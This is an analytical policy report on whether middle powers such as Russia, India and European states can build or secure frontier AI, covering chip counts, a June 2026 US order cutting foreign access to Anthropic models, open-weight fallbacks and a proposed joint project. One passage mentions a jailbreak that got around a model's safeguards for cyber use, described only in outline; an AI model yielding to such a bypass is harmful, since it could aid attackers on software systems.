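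Russia gets much of its AI from China, in the form of open-weight models. Yandex's own models handled 54% of the text processed on its business platform in the first half of 2026, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together handled 35%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Some Russian models are also built on Qwen, including YandexGPT 5 Pro and the models of T-Bank, a large digital bank. T-Bank says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. This is a sensible choice for a bank, but it leaves Russia with little practice at training from scratch, the most expensive part of the work.

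### How many chips Russia has

Nobody outside Russia seems to have a reliable count of the country's AI chips. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Yandex and Sber built supercomputers with about 4,600 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to around 1,500 H100s. AsiaOne reports that Russian developers still train on pre-war machines of this kind.

Smugglers and middlemen have brought more chips into Russia. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers there in five months, or about 8,900 chips if each server held eight. The United States sanctioned the company soon afterwards. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026), citing the Russian firm Kodik, reports that such imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and that delivery now takes six months instead of two.

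Two thousand to five thousand servers like Shreya's would hold 16,000 to 40,000 chips. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) reports that the most common AI chip in a survey of Russian companies was Nvidia's A4000, a desktop workstation card, so many imports were probably weaker. A reasonable guess for the whole country is therefore 10,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 alone has 20 to 110 times as many.

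| Compute | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's main pre-war supercomputers | About 1,500 | 0.1% |
| Chips Sarvam reportedly used | 4,096 | 0.4% |
| All of Russia, rough guess | 10,000–50,000 | 1–5% |
| All IndiaAI chips, if the average matched an H100 | 38,000 | 3% |
| A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output | 88,000 | 8% |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 100% |

Russia's national AI strategy also sets a modest target of one exaflop of supercomputing (a billion billion operations per second) by 2030. Reaching it would take about 500 H100s if measured in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, or about 15,000 in the 64-bit arithmetic that supercomputer rankings use.

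Some Russian experts are more positive. The Gaidar Institute's *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (2026) quotes Kirill Chernovol, who says Russia could claim to be a "secondary AI power" because it has about as many cloud clusters with AI chips as Japan or Singapore. But this comparison leaves out the clusters' size. Noetra, a Japanese project, plans a cluster of 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). That cluster alone would have at least four times the compute of all of Russia, even at the high end of the guess for Russia's total.

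### Drones, power shortages and emigration

Russia has the world's largest gas reserves, but utilities around Moscow, where most of its AI developers work, are refusing to connect new data centres, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Yandex and Sber sites that held about 11% of the country's data-centre capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that full repairs could take six months.

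President Vladimir Putin has since let Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is the obvious place, because it welcomes Russian companies and can still get American chips. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Together they would have the computing power of roughly 6,000 H100s, four times that of Russia's pre-war supercomputers. But the American rule of November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies to Russian customers too, above the same limit of about 750 H100s. Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, a supply-chain group led by the United States, so helping Russia avoid the rule would risk its standing in that group as well as its supply of chips.

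Russia has also lost many of the people it would need. Its digital minister estimated in late 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year. The number who worked on AI is unknown. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch cloud company that signed a deal worth at least $17 billion with Microsoft in 2025. The entire Russian market for AI software was worth $318 million that year. Kiselev thinks weak property rights and courts would hold Russian technology back even without sanctions, which is a reason to doubt that many emigrants would return if the war ended.

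### What would change the verdicts

A large private investor could improve India's position most. Reliance has already spent more than $30 billion building Jio from scratch, a mobile network that opened in 2016 and became the country's largest within a few years. If Reliance put its whole $110 billion into one AI program, it would spend about $16 billion a year. If computing power cost roughly as much per unit as in a European gigafactory, and chips got 30% cheaper each year, that would buy around 3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. A leading developer might have about 44 million by then.

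India could then have a good fast follower by about 2030, perhaps comparable to Moonshot today, but it still wouldn't have a frontier program. Reliance would also need a reason to compete with the American companies it hopes to serve. India wants its own AI chips within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*, but in November 2026 the government was still finalising the plan. Even if the first design succeeded, a foreign factory would probably have to make the chips.

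Chinese chips would matter more to Russia than money. Russia already spends more than three times as much on its armed forces as OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, so the government could fund a large program if it could find the hardware. Russia can't make that hardware itself, because its factories' best processes are about two decades old. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to China's best chips, but AsiaOne's source called the talks inconclusive. If Huawei sent Russia a tenth of its output every year at the 2026 level, Russia would need about 12 years to match what Colossus 2 has now. Under the optimistic forecast for Huawei's production in 2030, a tenth of that year's output would be enough, but by then a leading developer might have dozens of times its 2026 compute.

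Ending American sanctions would work faster. Russia could order chips at once and might have a large data centre running in two or three years. But matching OpenAI's compute budget in 2028 would cost 8% to 25% of Russian GDP, and few foreign investors would help pay for it.

Neither country can credibly threaten to leave a joint project and build frontier AI alone. India has the better alternative, since American companies want its engineers and its users. About 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week in early 2026. But most pay little or nothing, so blocking the service would hurt Indian businesses more than OpenAI. India's access to American technology also depends partly on its relations with Russia. In August 2025 the United States added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, and kept it until February 2026.

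Russia's fallback is to keep using Chinese open-weight models. They are good enough for banks and ministries, but any state with some chips can use them too, so they give Russia no special bargaining power.

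## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users

Most states without a frontier developer use American models over the internet. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was a general-purpose model available to hundreds of millions of people. Mythos was more specialised and unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and only selected organisations could use it.

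### Eighteen days without the newest models

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task.

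Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The government reportedly had no plans to control those models, which is hard to explain if its concern was purely technical. Anthropic was also already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate ban.

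On June 26 a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI limited the first release of its new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that foreign governments and companies still didn't know when they would get Anthropic's models back.

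The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became available abroad again on July 1 with tighter safeguards. On July 2, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping the most powerful models from allies.

The order was a fairly mild test for the states that depended on these models. It lasted 18 days by Rasser's count (*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026), and older Claude models kept working throughout. A government that fell out with Washington would probably lose more models for longer.

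### Whether an answer is an export

The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, the same instrument that stopped Nvidia's A100 sales to China in 2022. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to block exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The government had never used such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

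The order also treated a model's answers to a foreign user as exports, although BIS had long advised that remote use of American technology is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that legislators thought the agency lacked the power to regulate it. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible, and Harvard Law Review calls the question unsettled. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but even a quick ruling would have come after users had lost access.

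A ban on models takes effect much faster than a ban on chips. A state that can't buy more Nvidia chips can keep using the ones it has installed, but a state that uses Claude over the internet loses it entirely as soon as Anthropic cuts off access.

### Which governments asked, and which paid

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*.

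The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, also raised the ban with the Trump administration. Anthropic had given the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos only at the start of June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. ENISA and NATO lost access without notice.

On June 17, at the G7 summit in Évian, Emmanuel Macron looked for a way to give Europeans access to Anthropic's models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Washington issued an exemption nine days later, but it went to American organisations.

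No government seems to have regained access by making threats. Trump softened his position after meeting Anthropic's chief executive at the summit, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). A settlement between the US government and Anthropic later restored Fable for everyone at once.

Observers disagreed about what the order meant for allies. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats it as a significant step toward making such cut-offs normal. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost access to the models too, which supports his reading. But Washington refused Britain an exception and later granted exceptions to American organisations, so it doesn't seem to have given allies much priority.

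Politicians in France, Britain and the Netherlands called for more spending at home within a day of the order (Rennolds 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing with Canada, Britain and others. The order also prompted the $500 billion proposal for a joint project of middle powers.

Most of the large sums in the news that month predated the order or were only proposals. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a European plan from June 3 that targets €422 billion of investment over ten years, with no confirmed financing. Canada launched a $2.3 billion strategy on June 4, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

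| Government | Response in June 2026 | Money for AI at home |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Asked for an exemption, which Washington refused | £1.1 billion hardware plan, published in June |
| European Union | Raised the ban in Washington | €422 billion target, set before the order |
| France | Sought access through trusted partners; adopted a Mistral-based model | No sum announced with that decision |
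| Canada | Prime minister urged countries to "build out and diversify" | $2.3 billion strategy, launched before the order |
| India | Began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control | $5 billion a year proposed, not committed |

France took the quickest practical step. On June 16 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the country would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology, according to Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*. India's plans were less definite. Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, reports that the government had started work on a strategy. A figure of $5 billion a year came up in a public debate covered by Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. One year of spending at that level would be more than four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget.

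Two governments made substantial new funding commitments later in 2026. South Korea committed $3.5 billion to its frontier project, and Canada promised Cohere up to US$1.1 billion. Together, these sums equal about five weeks of OpenAI's planned compute spending for the year. The order was probably only one reason for these commitments, since South Korea was already unhappy with its model contest and Canada was joining a commercial funding round.

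The order doesn't seem to have made Mistral much more valuable either. In mid-June the company was reportedly in talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of around €20 billion. In September it raised that amount at a little over €21 billion.

### Open-weight models, and who could stop them

A government that loses access to an American model can switch to an open-weight one within days if it has somewhere to run it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the frontier by six or seven months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 could replace Fable for most office work, but it is well behind at hacking, so it would be a poor substitute for Mythos.

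Running such a model is cheap compared with building one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster imply $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. One copy of K3 would therefore need about $2 million to $3 million of hardware, and it could serve many users at once. A hundred copies would need about $190 million to $320 million. Britain's Isambard-AI already has enough chips for about 85 copies, although researchers are using them for other work.

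Nobody can switch off a copy of a Chinese model that a government has stored on its own computers, but access to the next version depends on Beijing. On July 7, Reuters reported that China was considering controls much like the American ones on exports of its models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

China published a draft on October 16 that covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would control the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The June order instead controlled that online use. The draft would therefore not affect a state that uses a Chinese model over the internet, though the state would still depend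 on the company's servers.

The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or research papers have already made public, so K3 and older models should stay available. Future open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but officials could still refuse them. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Peterson Institute's *Fable of the Mythos Saga* (2026), warn that Beijing's attitude could change if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

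The US government might restrict Chinese models too. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering this, 179 start-up founders and companies wrote to it in protest. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others also published a statement defending open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington. An American rule could stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models for foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough hardware to run them.

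Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. American controls on encryption software failed in a similar way in the 1990s, because people could copy the software and publish the methods. Woodward and Rogoyski accept much of this but reply that controls can fail slowly, and that a state locked out for a year would suffer in the meantime. Woodward and Rogoyski's argument is stronger for a state planning its defences, because AI models go out of date much faster than encryption software.

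If China stopped publishing its best models, Mistral's would be the obvious replacement. They are probably about a year behind the frontier, so the fallback would be five or six months further behind than it is now, which most ministries could accept.

### National models that don't aim for the frontier

A country that builds its own national model avoids depending on China, but usually still depends on the United States. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks national projects in its Sovereign AI Index (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70% of these projects have at least one foreign partner, and that about four-fifths of those partners are American. Japan and the UAE account for more than two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. The index concludes that building national data centres to avoid American cloud providers mostly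 shifts the dependence to other American technology, such as chips.

The effect of a cut-off depends on which layer of the AI stack a state gets from abroad. Installed chips keep working for years after a cut-off, which is long enough to negotiate or find another supplier.

Several researchers think Europe should accept being somewhat behind. Sandra Wachter of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost. According to The Decoder, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argues that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology during a conflict, and doesn't require self-sufficiency.

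Costs favour this approach. About every eight months, better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, so after three years the same ability takes about a twentieth as much. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. A group of British companies planned to release a national open-weight model, trained on Isambard-AI, in late 2026.

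Wachter's argument is weakest for cyber defence, where the gap is wider than in general test scores and attackers may be using a better model than the defenders. An older model can still sort through security logs and prioritise software patches, which is much of the daily work, but it probably won't find the flaws that a model like Mythos would.

Even the American government wants to avoid relying on one supplier. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to adapt models from several suppliers and keep control of their mission systems. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend that other states use at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, keep an open-weight model at home, and regularly test switching between them.

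### Galileo

Europe faced a similar risk with GPS. The United States could deny access in a crisis, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In 2002, European governments agreed to develop their own system, Galileo, despite American objections. Two years later, with Europe going ahead, the United States signed an agreement to make the two systems compatible. Galileo began offering its first services in December 2016.

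Phones now combine signals from GPS and Galileo, so Europeans benefit from Galileo even though the United States has never cut off GPS. A national AI model could also be useful every day. It would be much quicker to set up, since Galileo took 14 years and a government can install an open-weight model in weeks. But a fallback model starts out behind the leading models and needs replacing every year or so, whereas Galileo works about as well as GPS and its satellites last for more than a decade.

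Galileo also led to a failed threat to go it alone. When Britain left the EU, the remaining members wouldn't let it keep helping to develop Galileo's encrypted service for governments and armed forces. Britain said it would build its own satellites, at an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but the EU didn't improve its terms and Britain dropped the plan in 2020. Britain still had GPS, including the military signal, so it would have spent billions for little benefit, and the EU presumably knew that.

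### How a fallback improves the terms

A fallback can help a member of a joint project even if the member would never leave, because it makes a long dispute easier to bear. If both sides are equally patient, each ends up with roughly what it gets during the dispute plus half of their combined gain from agreeing.

Suppose a project yields $100 billion a year (an invented figure), which one member and the others must divide. The others get nothing during a deadlock and can switch off that member's access to the project's models.

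| Member's situation during the deadlock | What it gets, per year | Its share of the deal, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the project's models and has no fallback | −$40 billion | $30 billion |
| Depends on them, but a fallback covers most uses | −$10 billion | $45 billion |
| Doesn't depend on them and has no fallback | $0 | $50 billion |
| Doesn't depend on them and has a useful fallback | $20 billion | $60 billion |

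In the first two rows, the fallback saves the member $30 billion a year during the deadlock, which raises its share by half that amount. That gain could easily justify spending a few hundred million dollars on chips to run open-weight models.

In the last row, the member can use its fallback while still bargaining, which raises its share to $60 billion. With an ordinary outside option, it could get the $20 billion only by leaving for good, and the others would ignore that option because the member would get $50 billion by staying. The member doesn't have to threaten to leave, so the others need to believe only that the fallback works. Running several ministries on it for a week would persuade them better than an announcement.

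A member also needs to have something the others want. In June 2026 Britain still had older Claude models and could run open-weight ones, but that didn't help it get an exemption, because Washington wasn't asking Britain for anything in return. Members of a joint project would want each other's money, electricity or chips, so they would have more reason to compromise.

A fallback becomes less useful the longer the dispute lasts. A member that relied on a stored copy of a leading open-weight model would start six or seven months behind the frontier, and after a year it would be more than a year and a half behind. It would do best to settle within the first few months, while its model was still reasonably good.

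## A proposed joint project of middle powers

Middle powers that can't build frontier AI alone often have resources that others lack. Germany can borrow, France has spare nuclear power, the Netherlands and South Korea make products that chip factories need, and Canada has researchers and some hydroelectricity. In June 2026, days after the US order that cut off foreign users, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment described how such states could build frontier AI together. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, but calls his figures rough and warns that those for chips and data centres "might be off by a lot". He also thinks the project probably won't happen.

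### What the $500 billion would buy

A single company would build the models. It would work much like today's leading American developers, but the member governments would provide most of the money and own the company, at least at first. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the company, so that civil servants stay out of the technical work.

| Part of the budget | Cost over four years | What it covers |
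|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one before Rubin |
| Political compensation | $80 billion | Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions, money for people whom AI harms |
| Staff | $65 billion | Seven founders, 150 senior researchers, 3,000 technical staff |
| Company purchases | $25 billion | Roughly half of the middle powers' AI developers |
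| Early compute | $25 billion | Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new sites open |
| Energy and grid | $13 billion | Electricity, power plants, grid improvements |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | American coding agents for the first 18 months |
| Total | $486–511 billion | |

Some of these guesses are reasonable. If the project's staff used AI agents as much as OpenAI's median researcher did in October 2026, they would use about $2.8 billion worth in 18 months, close to Leicht's $3 billion. Each member of the technical staff would cost over $3 million a year, because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. The chips would cost $92,000 to $100,000 each, including their share of the data centre. That is 60% to 70% more than in the EU's gigafactory plan, but Leicht adds a premium for inexperience and a tight market.

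The budget for company purchases is already too small. Investors have since valued Mistral at over €21 billion and Cohere at C$35.7 billion, so buying those two alone would now cost about $50 billion.

It is also doubtful that 3 million chips would keep the project at the frontier, though they might be enough to reach it. They would match roughly 7.5 to 11 million H100s in computing power. OpenAI was on course for the equivalent of about 7 million at the end of 2026. If half of that still goes to serving customers, the project's fleet would be two to three times as large as OpenAI's research fleet. But if OpenAI's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its research fleet will catch up with the project's between late 2027 and spring 2028, long before the four years are over. Better chips would let the budget buy more compute, but they would help OpenAI too.

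In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the project's cost. At that rate, the project would cost $600 billion in December 2026.

### Could one country pay?

Leicht writes that no government could fund the project alone. Spread evenly over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year. The table compares this annual amount with the size of five economies and with their defence spending, as estimated by SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute.

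| Country | $125 billion as a share of 2026 GDP | Defence spending in 2025 | $125 billion compared with defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.3% | $114 billion | 1.1 times |
| Japan | 2.8% | $62 billion | 2.0 times |
| Britain | 3.0% | $89 billion | 1.4 times |
| France | 3.5% | $68 billion | 1.8 times |
| South Korea | 6.4% | $48 billion | 2.6 times |

Taken literally, the claim is wrong for Germany. The project would cost it about as much as its armed forces, a huge but not impossible sum. Poland raised its defence spending from 1.9% of GDP in 2016 to 4.5% in 2025, a bigger increase than Germany would need. Germany has promised to raise its defence spending from 2.3% to 3.5% of GDP by 2029, and it can borrow for any military spending above 1% of GDP. Japan and Britain could probably also pay in an emergency. The claim looks right for South Korea.

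Leicht's claim is much stronger if the project has to keep up with the leaders. Matching OpenAI's compute budget in 2028 would cost roughly $200 billion to $610 billion, which is 4% to 11% of German GDP but 0.8% to 2.4% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. One rich country could pay for an attempt, but it would need partners to keep up in later years.

Seven months earlier, 29 researchers and policy experts, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, had made a similar argument in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025). The paper argues that no single middle power could sustain a frontier program without something like a war economy. Its cost projections don't show this, because they cover only the leading computing cluster and the leading training run, and a frontier program requires more than that. The projected costs for 2028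 are $20.6 billion for the cluster and $6.6 billion for the training run, and Germany could pay for both with about half of one percent of its GDP. For 2026, the paper projects a cost of $5.7 billion for the leading cluster, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year.

$125 billion a year is about 0.5% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, so the main barrier is political will rather than money. Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share now, since the project has no clear customers and is vulnerable to American pressure. Brookings likewise finds that the EU's obstacles are political and legal, not financial. Every member state must agree to the EU's long-term budget, new sources of revenue also need national ratification, and opponents would probably challenge any new joint borrowing in court.

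If governments did have the political will, access to chips would become the main barrier. Nvidia makes enough, since the 3 million needed over four years would be about 13% of its output at the 2026 rate. But other customers want those chips, and the US government could forbid the sale.

### The members

Leicht's core group is the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe would bring most of the money and industry, while Canada and Australia would be good places for data centres. He would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join at any time, perhaps at a higher price if they waited. But he doubts they could be relied on to join, because they depend heavily on the United States for security. Other states could pay for guaranteed access without getting full votes.

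Starting small makes sense, because a project that relies on a member and then loses it may be worse off than one that never had it. But the core group would lack Japan's chip chemicals and the two South Korean companies that make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. It would have ASML, the German companies that make ASML's mirrors and lasers, and Mistral.

A joint project would also compete with Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group whose declaration had 24 signatories by September 2026, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which would tell governments that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the draft didn't name China, and its wording could also cover a joint project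 of middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

### Threatening to withhold inputs

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" against a chip cut-off. If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling to the project, the members would restrict exports of EUV machines and raw materials, and of memory chips if East Asian states had joined. Nvidia can't make its products without these, so it would have a strong reason to lobby the White House on the project's behalf. The members would ask only to keep buying chips, and Washington might agree if it expected the project to fail anyway.

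The shield's biggest weakness is timing, because Washington can stop chip deliveries within days, while a halt to ASML's deliveries wouldn't hurt American developers much until about 2028. A halt to South Korean memory exports would hurt them after about four months, but Leicht doubts that South Korea would join. The core group could hurt them sooner by withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts. That would also damage the factories that make the project's own chips, and Washington could respond by blocking exports of the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego.

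This protection would also weaken as the project improved. The US government can easily tolerate a project it considers hopeless, but a nearly successful one would worry its intelligence agencies enough to make a damaging fight over supplies seem worthwhile. The members would do best to buy as many chips as possible early, while few Americans took them seriously.

Brookings opposes any use of chip inputs as a weapon, because it would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers stockpiles, several suppliers and software that can move between clouds. This is good advice for a modest project that could survive a few months without deliveries, but it would help a frontier project less, because such a project needs new chips constantly and would have trouble stockpiling them in a shortage.

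None of this addresses pressure the United States could apply outside AI. Leicht told Reed that Washington could impose tariffs, stop sharing intelligence or reduce its support for Ukraine, and that no AI policy could prevent this.

### Two years to a frontier model

Leicht thinks the project could have a frontier model within about two years of its launch if things go well. The staff would start on rented chips and public supercomputers while builders prepared the large sites. Within months of the first clusters opening, the company would produce a rudimentary model a few months behind the frontier. It would then use that model's coding agents to speed up its own research and depend less on American agents.

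The plan relies on hiring people from the leading labs, who would bring those labs' methods with them. Leicht calls this a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage and warns that it may not work for much longer, because the labs increasingly keep their teams apart. The project would also need American coding agents at the start, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building rival ones.

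Construction is the clearest problem with the schedule. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea, 42 in Germany, and between two and three years in most of the other countries they studied. A German site approved in January 2027 would therefore start up in mid-2030, and Leicht's project needs 5 or 6 gigawatts. France could move faster, since it has identified four sites near power stations that could connect to the grid almost immediately. OpenAI got the first part of its Texas site running in 13 months. If a French site matched that, the project would have its first large cluster in early 2028, less than a year before Leicht's deadline.

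Until then, the project would depend on the $25 billion for early compute. That would pay for 20 months of a lease like Anthropic's at Colossus, which covers about 300,000 H100-equivalents at one site and part of another. That much compute is enough to train a good model but far less than the leading developers use for research. American companies also own most of the chips for rent, and Washington could tell them to stop renting to the project.

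xAI's early progress suggests that two years isn't absurd, but xAI could build in Tennessee and buy its chips without asking a foreign government. For the middle powers, a model about a year behind the frontier by 2029 looks more likely.

### How one defection can break a group

A group of states can credibly threaten to leave a project even if no member could do so alone. Suppose four middle powers belong to a joint AI project led by the United States, and staying is worth $100 billion to each. One has money, another makes memory chips, and the other two have electricity and researchers. As in the earlier example, building frontier AI would cost $500 billion and success would be worth $2 trillion. Those who leave together split the costs and the prize equally. The chances of success are invented.

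| Who leaves | Chance of success | Value of leaving, per member | Value of staying, per member | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 5% | −$400 billion | $100 billion | empty |
| All four together | 60% | $175 billion | $100 billion | credible |
| Three, after one defects | 35% | $67 billion | $100 billion | empty |

The United States would have to offer each of the four members another $75 billion, or $300 billion in total, to keep them all by improving their terms. But it could instead pay just over $75 billion to one member. The other three would then be better off staying on the old terms, so ending the threat would cost about a quarter as much.

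The bribe could be even smaller if a member expects another to defect. That member would compare the American offer with the $100 billion it will get anyway once the group collapses, rather than with $175 billion, so it would accept almost any extra payment. Each member then has a reason to defect before the others do, even though all four would gain by staying in the group.

Leicht's remedy is to make members irreversibly commit most of their money and other resources. In the example, all four would pay their $125 billion share at the start and lose it if they left. A defector would then give up an expected $300 billion share of the prize, so Washington would have to offer it more than $200 billion on top of the $100 billion for staying. If it left anyway, the other three would carry on, because the project would already be paid for and each would have an expected prize of about $233 billion.

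But early payments protect the members only after they have paid, and Washington can make its offers while parliaments are still debating. The payments also don't help if a departing member takes away something money can't replace, such as South Korean memory chips.

Leicht thinks Britain is the most likely target for an American offer. Britain starts outside the group in his plan, so losing it would harm the project less than losing the Netherlands or Germany. EU membership makes it harder for those two to leave, but any national government could still delay funding or export decisions.

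In late 2026 the core group's threat to build frontier AI isn't credible, because the group has no committed money and no secure source of chips. A reasonable guess is that it would have a 10% to 15% chance of keeping up with the leaders through 2030, or 20% to 25% if Britain, Japan and South Korea joined and stayed. With the costs and prize in the example, a project needs a 25% chance to break even, and a higher one to make leaving better than accepting a decent offer.

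### Is a partial success worth having?

The *Blueprint* describes a less confrontational project that would combine Europe's public supercomputers and planned gigafactories with other members' resources. A short version on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, gives the authors' own views. It compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, so sharing that cost saves the most money. Each country can then pay for as many copies as it needs.

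The *Blueprint* is optimistic about talent because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have spent their careers in California, so it is better evidence of how many might be persuaded to return than of how many are available. Abecassis and colleagues also acknowledge in their notes that the project would need American chips. Unlike Leicht, they have no plan for losing access to them beyond investing in chipmaking.

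They do think the project would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, since it would leave its members with researchers, data and better infrastructure. Leicht disagrees. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models, a follower can't see what to copy, and a second-best model won't protect anyone. If the United States keeps selling them, he argues, a state might as well buy them.

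This leaves out the cases in between, such as a short cut-off like June's, when a decent fallback would help. But a state can get most of that benefit far more cheaply from an existing open-weight model. A joint project that fell short would add much more if China stopped publishing its best models.

Brookings proposes that middle powers start with AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where they have good data and customers who care about more than price. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and governments would promise to buy the results. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so 5% of that would nearly match Leicht's annual budget without new borrowing. The project could give its members useful products and some protection against foreign pressure, but it isn't designed to produce frontier models, so it wouldn't let members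 credibly threaten to build such models on their own.

### Trading compute and components for access

The Carnegie Endowment's proposed "compute coalition" would keep middle powers in an American-led group. Members would speed up approvals for each other's data centres, secure their supply chains and do joint research on AI safety. They would form a loose network and would not build or vote on a shared model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that allies have reason to worry about American reliability, but argue that a bloc without the United States would serve most middle powers less well because American technology and capital are indispensable.

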